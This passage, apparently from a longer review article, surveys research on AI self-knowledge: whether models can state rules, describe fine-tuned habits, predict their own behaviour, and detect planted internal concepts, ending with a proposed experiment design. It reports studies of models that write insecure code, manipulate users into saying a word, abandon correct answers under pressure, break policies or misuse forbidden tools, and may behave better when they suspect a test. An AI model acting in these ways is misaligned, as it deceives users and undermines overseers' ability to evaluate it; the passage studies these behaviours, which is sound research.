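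This resembles a person who rejects MXVT without being able to explain why, and knowledge of fragments may explain it too. Each legal two-word phrase appeared four times on average in the study sentences, so GPT-4o could have rejected any sentence with an unfamiliar phrase. This would fit *MIRAGE* (2024), which found that models rely on similar examples when they generalize. The other model, o3-mini, rejected nearly everything. In many runs, it accurately explained that it had used the poor strategy of accepting only exact matches with the study sentences.

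### Stating the rule behind a classification

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) used rules that fit into one short sentence. A model was given five-word strings, each labeled true or false according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and had to label a new string. In other tests, it had to state the rule behind the labeled strings or choose it from two options.

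To check that the labels followed the rule, the researchers altered some strings, for example by changing "paris" to "parisian". They then looked at the three kinds of rule each model had applied best.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels ordinary strings correctly | 99% | 100% |
| Labels altered strings correctly | 90% | 93% |
| Chooses the right rule from two | 45% | 100% |
| States the rule in its own words | 7% | 72% |

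GPT-4's results resemble findings in people, who also do better at recognizing an answer than at producing one. GPT-3 could do neither, although it labeled strings well. This may be partly because GPT-3 had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

GPT-4's success doesn't show that it had access to the process behind its labels. The prompt that asked for the rule also contained the labeled strings, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule afresh from those strings, as an outsider could. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from access to the original process.

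Later models are better at such puzzles, but the rules they find are not always the ones researchers had in mind. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles in which a hidden rule changes a grid of colored squares, and asked for both the rule and the new grid. With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But even the best models' rules expressed the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

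In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead ranked the objects by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each color, and removed the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

Dulany's students also reported rules that only partly matched the experimenter's grammar, and their rules predicted their judgments. Similarly, in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid followed from its stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct. It would therefore be a mistake to count Gemini's rule as a failure of self-report. However, these models can reason at length before they answer, which makes them more like people deliberately searching for a rule than people memorizing strings.

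The models could also state the right rule and still apply it badly. When they saw the puzzles as images, none solved more than 29%, but a substantial share of the rules they stated were the intended ones. People who have been told about a diagonal category boundary can have the same difficulty.

### Describing habits learned in training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe habits that their training examples showed but never named. They fine-tuned the models, training them further on a narrow set of examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code could state, "The code I write is insecure".

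Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments with freely available models. One model learned to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Another learned to write insecure code. A third learned to steer a conversation to get the other person to say a secret word. The researchers then asked the models about themselves and counted the answers that fit the trained habit.

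| Trained habit | Answers that fit the habit |
|---|---|
| Making risky choices | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82–85% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 66–72% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 56–68% |

The ranges come from two versions of the training, one of which changed far fewer weights. Unlike GPT-4, the models could not reread the training examples to find the answer, because the questions did not include them.

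The nearest human counterpart is someone who learns a rule-based category from feedback and can then state the rule. But the models had an easier task, because "risky" and "insecure" are ordinary words and some questions supplied them, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A one-word answer also leaves out how large a reward must be before the model will gamble on it.

Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding the same set of numbers to a model's internal activity for every question. Training may therefore have made risk more prominent in everything the model wrote, including its choices and its answers about itself. Anxiety might likewise lead a person to choose cautiously and to call herself cautious, without her having reviewed her choices.

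Earlier, Sherburn and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model was much worse at describing what it had learned. They trained GPT-3 until it labeled strings correctly more than 90% of the time for ten kinds of rule, but it stated the correct rule in none of 200 attempts, even with labeled strings in the prompt. After they also trained it on explanations of other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten. Betley's models were newer and had learned broad tendencies instead of arbitrary rules about words, so it is unclear which difference explains the better results.

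Researchers can also test a description by using it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemma model an invented word that produced a certain kind of answer, such as a short or flattering one, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They asked Gemma what the word meant, then replaced the word with its description in a new request. On average, the invented word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, and the longer descriptions closed 83%.

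This resembles Mathews's experiment, in which learners wrote instructions for a partner, but here the partner is the same model, and a description can work for a model without meaning much to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a different Google model also gave much shorter answers.

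### Reports that lag behind choices

The sugar factory learners improved about 40 trials before their instructions became useful to other people. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found a similar delay in a language model. They trained it to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences about five features of some product. A character's score for an option is the sum of the option's feature values, each scaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied by the weight the character gives that feature.

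Suppose a character choosing between two washing machines gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −20, and the machines' other features are the same. The quieter, more expensive machine has a noise of 0.2 and a price of 0.9, so it scores −20 − 18 = −38. The other has a noise of 0.6 and a price of 0.1, so it scores −60 − 2 = −62, and the character prefers the first. During training, the model saw the options and the right choice but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to report the weights as numbers.

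| Stage of training | Correlation between choices and trained preferences | Correlation between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | .82 | .25 |
| Later | .92 | .83 |

At the earlier stage, the model chose well but could barely describe its choices. Its reports later became accurate, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Because the weights were random, the model could not have worked out the answers from common sense about washing machines.

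The sugar factory learners may have needed time to find general advice, but that can't easily explain the model's delay, because its reports concerned the same five weights that its choices revealed. The unexpected-event hypothesis doesn't fit the model either, since its training gave it no occasion to notice its own behavior and search for a reason.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences have to be stored where the model's existing machinery for producing descriptions can use them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the preferences moved to earlier layers as the reports improved. In a smaller model with 40 layers, the reports were also more accurate when the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20. This is a little like the graded account of awareness, except that the location of the knowledge seems to matter. Only the largest of the five model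 sizes in the main comparison showed the delayed improvement.

### A ban that a model failed to list

A September 2026 study seems to show that training made a model worse at reporting the rules it had learned. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version imitated recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients, and another received rewards for leaving them out. The training requests never mentioned a ban. Agarwal then asked each version about 100 new dishes.

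| | Before training | Imitation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when listing what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one when listing what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The untrained model scored 0.48 because it sometimes named one of the five ingredients as something it would avoid, and the test counted this as correct. It had no ban to report, so the fall to 0.16 after training doesn't mean that the model lost self-knowledge. But 0.16 is still very low, and the trained model may resemble someone who follows a rule without being able to report it.

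The last row suggests why the score of 0.16 was so low. The trained models also stopped naming the ingredients when asked what a chef would use, so they had apparently learned to avoid the words in any context. A model that avoids writing "garlic" will have trouble listing garlic as something it avoids. The nearest human comparison may be someone who has trained herself never to say a certain word. If she were asked which word it was, her silence would be poor evidence that she didn't know. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the training did not raise the score.

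Agarwal concludes that the model fails only at listing the ban on request, because its answers about which ingredients it would use matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time. Always guessing what it usually did with each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time. But a list of ingredients is a sample of the trained behavior, so it can match the recipes even if the model doesn't know about a ban. Another problem is that the model avoided garlic in only 19% of recipes in this analysis, which is hard to reconcile with a model that left out all five ingredients about 90% of the time.

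### Grammar, colors and sums

Models learn most of what they can do from enormous amounts of human writing, before any fine-tuning for an experiment. Like native speakers, they pick up grammar from exposure to language, and researchers can check whether a model's answers about grammar match its use of grammar.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested language models in 101 languages with pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending. They checked whether each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, then asked it which sentence was correct. The largest instruction-following models from six families averaged 78% accuracy on the probability test and 70% when asked.

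The gap varied widely between models. Llama 3 scored 79% when judged by its probabilities and 57% when asked, while Gemma 4 scored 76% and 82%. In languages with little written material online, the models knew too little grammar for a gap to show. The models also only had to answer 1 or 2, so the question tested whether they could identify the correct sentence, not whether they could explain the rule. A speaker who rejects "a red big ball" but can't say why would pass both tests.

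Models sometimes state a rule and then break it. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) compares people with models that can process images. Both stated how much of an object a color must cover before the object counts as that color. People followed their rules, but the models often used the color name when the color covered far less of the object than their rules required. The models broke their rules most often when the color covered 20% to 50% of the object. The rules a model stated also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them.

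A language model can explain its arithmetic with a standard method that it did not use. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

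Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their judgments in much the same way. But the explanations come from different sources. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating the many human explanations of addition in its training data, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculation. A person who describes carrying has usually also practiced it, so her explanation may at least describe how she learned to add. Participants in a grammar experiment have no textbook for the grammar they studied, so they can't repeat a standard explanation of it.

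The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so Claude might also have used something like carrying that the researchers didn't see. Whether "I carried the 1" is a faithful explanation also depends on the definition. Sherburn and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes a model's behavior on a wide range of examples. Claude's explanation would meet that standard whenever its sums were right, because carrying gives the same answers, even though it fails as an account of how Claude reached them.

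## How should a test of AI self-knowledge be designed?

A test should first measure what a model does, then ask the same question about that behavior of both the model and an outsider who has the same evidence. Without the outsider, a model can seem to know itself when it only knows how AI systems usually behave. In a large comparison from September 2026, models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The evidence is stronger that models can report preferences they learned in training, and that they sometimes notice when researchers alter their internal activity.

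### Can models predict what they will do?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 model entries from six developers on nine evaluations of behavior such as discriminating between applicants, lying under pressure and breaking an employer's rules. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each count as two entries because they ran with and without extra reasoning.

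Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. The model answered 20 exam questions in each of 57 subjects, and a user then insisted that a different answer was right. If the model gave up 6 of its 15 correct answers in physics, its rate for physics was 40%. In separate conversations, they described this situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

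They scored these predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A model could therefore score well by correctly predicting that it gives way more often in law than in physics, even if it underestimated both rates.

| Who predicts | Information | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | .16 |
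| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other situations | .19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | .28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | .24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | .28 |
| The other models, each about itself (averaged) | The exact test items | .35 |
| Nobody (the other models' measured rates, averaged) | None about this model | .53 |

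More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The score of .04 is so low partly because of blanket predictions of no change. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would change its answer in 0% of cases in every subject. Identical predictions can't show in which subjects the model changes its answer more often, so it scored zero.

Measuring the behavior first avoids the mistake of the early grammar experiments, in which researchers asked for rules that people may never have learned. But knowing how often a behavior occurs doesn't show what causes it. These results are about whether models can predict their own behavior, and a model might do that well without being able to explain that behavior.

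### How accurate could a prediction be?

Even perfect predictions would not correlate perfectly with measured rates, because the measurements contain error. If a model's true rate of giving way is 30%, its rate on 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, which is the correlation that a perfect predictor could expect:

Noise ceiling = √(reliability of the measured rates)

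If the reliability is .64, the ceiling is .80, so a correlation of .24 is 30% of the ceiling. For models that saw the exact test items, the median was 27% of the ceiling. Measurement error therefore explains only a small part of their poor scores.

Blandfort and Pawar left out any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below .5, which removed six of the 108 combinations. They removed another nine because the model never showed the behavior, which left no variation to predict. This is reasonable for a correlation, but it means that a model gets no credit for correctly predicting that it will never resort to blackmail.

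Researchers also need to know how much of the behavior is peculiar to one model. If every model gives way in the same subjects, a model that knows how AI systems behave will look as if it knows itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share like this:

Model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' rates / noise ceiling)²

With a correlation of .72 and a ceiling of .90, the share is 1 − (.72/.90)² = .36, or 36%. It was only about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard. If a model can't predict its own exam results better than others can, that is therefore little evidence about its self-knowledge. The share was about 97% for an evaluation in which a customer presses an airline's AI agent to break company policy. That evaluation should be a better test of self-knowledge, but it had only seven test situations, and the models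 saw only the start of each conversation before predicting how it would end.

### Asking in several formats

Some questions fail to bring out what a learner knows, so Shanks and St. John require awareness tests to be sensitive. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to make them act in a certain way, the correlation rose from .04 to .22. A model can answer this question without reporting how often it acts that way.

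Researchers also borrowed a method from surveys on embarrassing subjects. The model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in. By comparing lists with and without the sensitive behavior, researchers can estimate the rate of that behavior without the model having to state it. In a preliminary test on six models, the correlation was zero.

Researchers should try a question format on several models before they rely on it, because a format that works for one model may not work for others. Llama 4 Maverick predicted its own misuse of forbidden tools with a correlation of .47 when the question was in slang and included a statement that models do this all the time. The same wording did not reliably help the other models.

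The models gave similar answers when asked again, with a reliability of .8 to .95, so unstable answers don't explain the poor predictions. Their answers were also biased: when a high rate meant misbehavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so another team should check it.

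### Choosing the cases in advance

Researchers who look for self-knowledge in enough places will find some by luck, and lucky scores tend to fall when someone measures again. For eight of their evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar therefore split the situations into a development set and a test set. They used the development set to choose wordings and settings, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the test set once.

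In the development set, models seemed to show self-knowledge in two evaluations. Their predictions fit their own behavior better than other models' behavior, by .21 for misuse of forbidden tools and .17 for exam accuracy. In the test set, these advantages fell to −.11 and .03. Of the 13 outcomes Blandfort and Pawar had specified, nine held, one partly held and three did not.

### Who is a fair outsider?

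The question about AI agents in general is an imperfect control, because the same model answers it and might base its answer on what it would do itself. This may be why, when models saw exam questions and predicted how another named model would do, their predictions fit their own results better than the named model's (.28 compared with .21). A model could therefore have some self-knowledge even if it scored equally on the two questions.

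Using other models' answers avoids this problem, but averaging them gives them an advantage because some of their individual errors cancel out. A fairer test takes one model at a time and compares how well its predictions fit its own behavior with how well they fit other models' behavior. With the exact items, the predictions correlated .27 with the model's own behavior and .25 with other models' behavior.

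A different model can also be a poor outsider if it works very differently from the model being tested. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by comparing 21 models of varying similarity, some of which differed only in the random numbers that set their starting point. As in Chen and Jumelet's experiment, they compared the probabilities a model gave to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with its answers to questions about those sentences.

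If a model has access to its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and her coauthors found no such advantage once they allowed for how similar the models were. They got the same result in a second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, even when the text was nonsense and there was no right answer.

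The most similar pairs of models were a demanding comparison because their probabilities were so alike that little was unique to either model. Less similar models left more room for self-knowledge to give an advantage, but none appeared.

### Does the access have to be privileged?

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection in a model should require privileged access, meaning that the model gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could using the same amount of computation or less. They test this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model that has just written something bizarre can guess that its temperature is high, but so can any other model that reads the text. In their experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than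 that of other models.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) defends a less demanding definition, which requires only that a self-report draw on the model's internal activity at the time. Which definition to use depends on what the test is for. A developer who wants to know whether a model will misuse a tool can use any accurate prediction, whether or not it comes from privileged access. But if an outsider predicts just as well, the developer has little reason to prefer the model's own answer, especially if that answer is biased in the model's favor.

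### Positive results from training

*Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 overview, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. The best-known positive result is in *Looking Inward* (2024). Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, without writing the answers out. Models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on the same facts could predict them.

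A model could do this by computing its answer internally and then picking out the second character. That would give it a narrow advantage over outsiders. When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama 3.3 similar training, its accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 46% to 74%, but its self-reports about behavior across many situations hardly improved, with the correlation going from .18 to .19. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behavior, and each model's predictions were no better than those of the other model trained on the same data.

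In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report what drives their choices. They devised a task in which researchers train a model on fictional characters' random preferences, and so know what should drive its choices. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same task.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before learning the preferences | .10 | −.01 |
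| Reports after learning the preferences | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

The numbers are correlations between the reported weights and the weights behind the trained model's choices. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report on half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

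This is good evidence that the models had knowledge they could put into words. But it isn't evidence of privileged access, because an outsider who had seen the same training choices could also have worked out the weights. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught the models to give matching descriptions without drawing on whatever drives their choices.

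### Planting a state and asking about it

Researchers can also create an internal state themselves, so that they know the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produced inside a model. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might plant a thought, added the recorded pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

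With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never reported detecting one. A success counted only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text. Planting a concept also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions.

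A test of AI self-knowledge needs trials in which no thought is planted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a version of Google's Gemma 3 not yet trained as an assistant claimed to notice a planted thought in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without. The assistant version gave no false alarms but noticed only 11% of the planted thoughts. When researchers removed an internal pattern involved in refusing requests, the assistant version noticed 64%, and its false alarm rate rose to 7%. Its training had apparently taught it to deny having thoughts, which hid some of what it could detect.

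Detecting a change is easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models. Qwen3 detected the planted pattern up to 54% of the time, depending on where they planted it, but named it correctly at most 14% of the time. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has happened and then make up a plausible account of it.

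Their controls also show that the experiment can easily mislead. When they asked Qwen3 whether another model had a planted thought, it often said yes about as readily as when they asked about Qwen3 itself. They found settings where it said yes more often about itself, but in one of those it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands.

A question with several possible answers reduces this bias. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three models which one. All three did better than the 10% expected from guessing. When they wrote the concept's name at that position instead of planting it, accuracy was low, so the models weren't just picking out an unusual word.

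Planted states provide the best evidence so far for privileged access, because an outsider reading the same conversation can't tell that anything was planted. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests checking for this access by training a second model to predict the first one's answers. But noticing a planted state is very different from knowing how often one gives way to a user, because the planted state is present in the model's activity when the question is asked, while a tendency shows only across many conversations.

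### What is different about testing a model?

Researchers can put each question to an identical copy of the model that has no memory of the other questions. In human experiments, a question during learning can make people notice what they would have missed, and a question afterward may come too late to capture what they knew. With a model, researchers can measure choices in one set of conversations and collect reports in another, as many times as they need.

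Researchers can also examine whether a model's choices and reports rely on the same parts of the model. Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports. These contributions were more alike in 32 models that reported accurately than in 32 that did not (average similarity .34 compared with .08). This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same parts as the choices. The groups overlapped, though, so a low similarity score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are unreliable.

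Training a model to report on its own behavior can change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict how much more often they would endorse a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". After the training, this difference had shifted by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 and 5 in Gemma 4. Researchers therefore have to measure the behavior again after training and score the model's reports against the new results.

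A model may also suspect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. People try to please experimenters too, but a model's behavior in tests may be the only evidence its developer has. Some frontier models never misbehaved in several of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, and we can't tell from the controls whether those models were well behaved or had recognized a test. If a model says it would never break a rule, and never does so in a test, that agreement may be weak evidence of what it will do for real users.

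### One complete design

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can report how it chooses apartments. They give each of 100 fictional characters random weights for rent, size, noise, light and distance from work, and generate 50 choices per character. They train two copies of the model, A and B, on these 5,000 choices in different random orders. A third copy, C, gets no training on the choices.

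Training is imperfect, so A and B will have slightly different preferences. Suppose the training choices give noise a weight of −80 for Macbeth, but new choices show that A uses −50 and B uses −70. An outsider who had studied the training choices would estimate −80. If A reports about −50 and B about −70, each has information about itself that the training choices don't contain.

Before asking for any reports, the researchers have A and B make several hundred new choices per character, each in its own conversation. They estimate the weights separately from odd and even choices to find their reliability. It has to be very high, because the differences between two similar copies are small:

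Reliability of the differences = (reliability of each copy's weights − correlation between the copies) / (1 − correlation between the copies)

If the copies' weights correlate at .80 and have a reliability of .90, the differences between them have a reliability of only .50. Collecting about 3.6 times as many choices would raise the weights' reliability to .97. With less noise, the correlation between the copies would also rise, to about .86, and the reliability of the differences would be about .78.

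The researchers then ask all three copies to report the weights as numbers and, in other conversations, to say which of two features matters more. They use 50 characters to settle the wording and save the other 50 for the final test. They exclude a character only if the choices are too inconsistent, and they decide this before seeing any reports. They also put some choices into ordinary requests for help, to check that the copies use the same weights when nothing looks like a test.

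To test for privileged access, they subtract B's reported weight from A's for every feature, do the same with the measured weights, and correlate the two sets of differences. Fifty characters with five features each give 250 differences. If the reports contained no privileged information and the differences were independent, the correlation would usually fall within about .12 of zero. The actual range would be somewhat wider because one character's features aren't independent.

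Finally, the researchers replace the parts of A that contribute most to its choices with the matching parts of B. This should make A's choices more like B's, and the researchers check whether A's reports become more like B's too.

| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| A and B report their weights no better than C does | There is no sign that they can report what they learned |
| A and B do better than C, but differences in their reports don't follow differences in their choices | They can report what the training taught, with no sign of privileged access |
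| Differences in their reports follow differences in their choices | Each has information about itself that an equally trained copy lacks |
| Replacing parts of A changes its choices and its reports in the same way | Its reports depend on parts that also drive its choices |
| Replacing parts of A changes only its choices | Its reports may rely on information stored elsewhere |
| A and B are accurate in only one format | They have some reportable knowledge, but the result may depend on that format |
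| A and B use different weights in ordinary requests | Their reports may describe only how they behave in tests |

A finding of no privileged access would mean little if the differences between A and B were too small or unreliable to measure. Even the most positive result would apply only to apartments and would not show that the model can predict when it will give in to an insistent user. Researchers could make the same comparison for that behavior, but two copies with the same training might give in at almost the same rate, so there would be little for either to know about itself that wasn't also true of the other.
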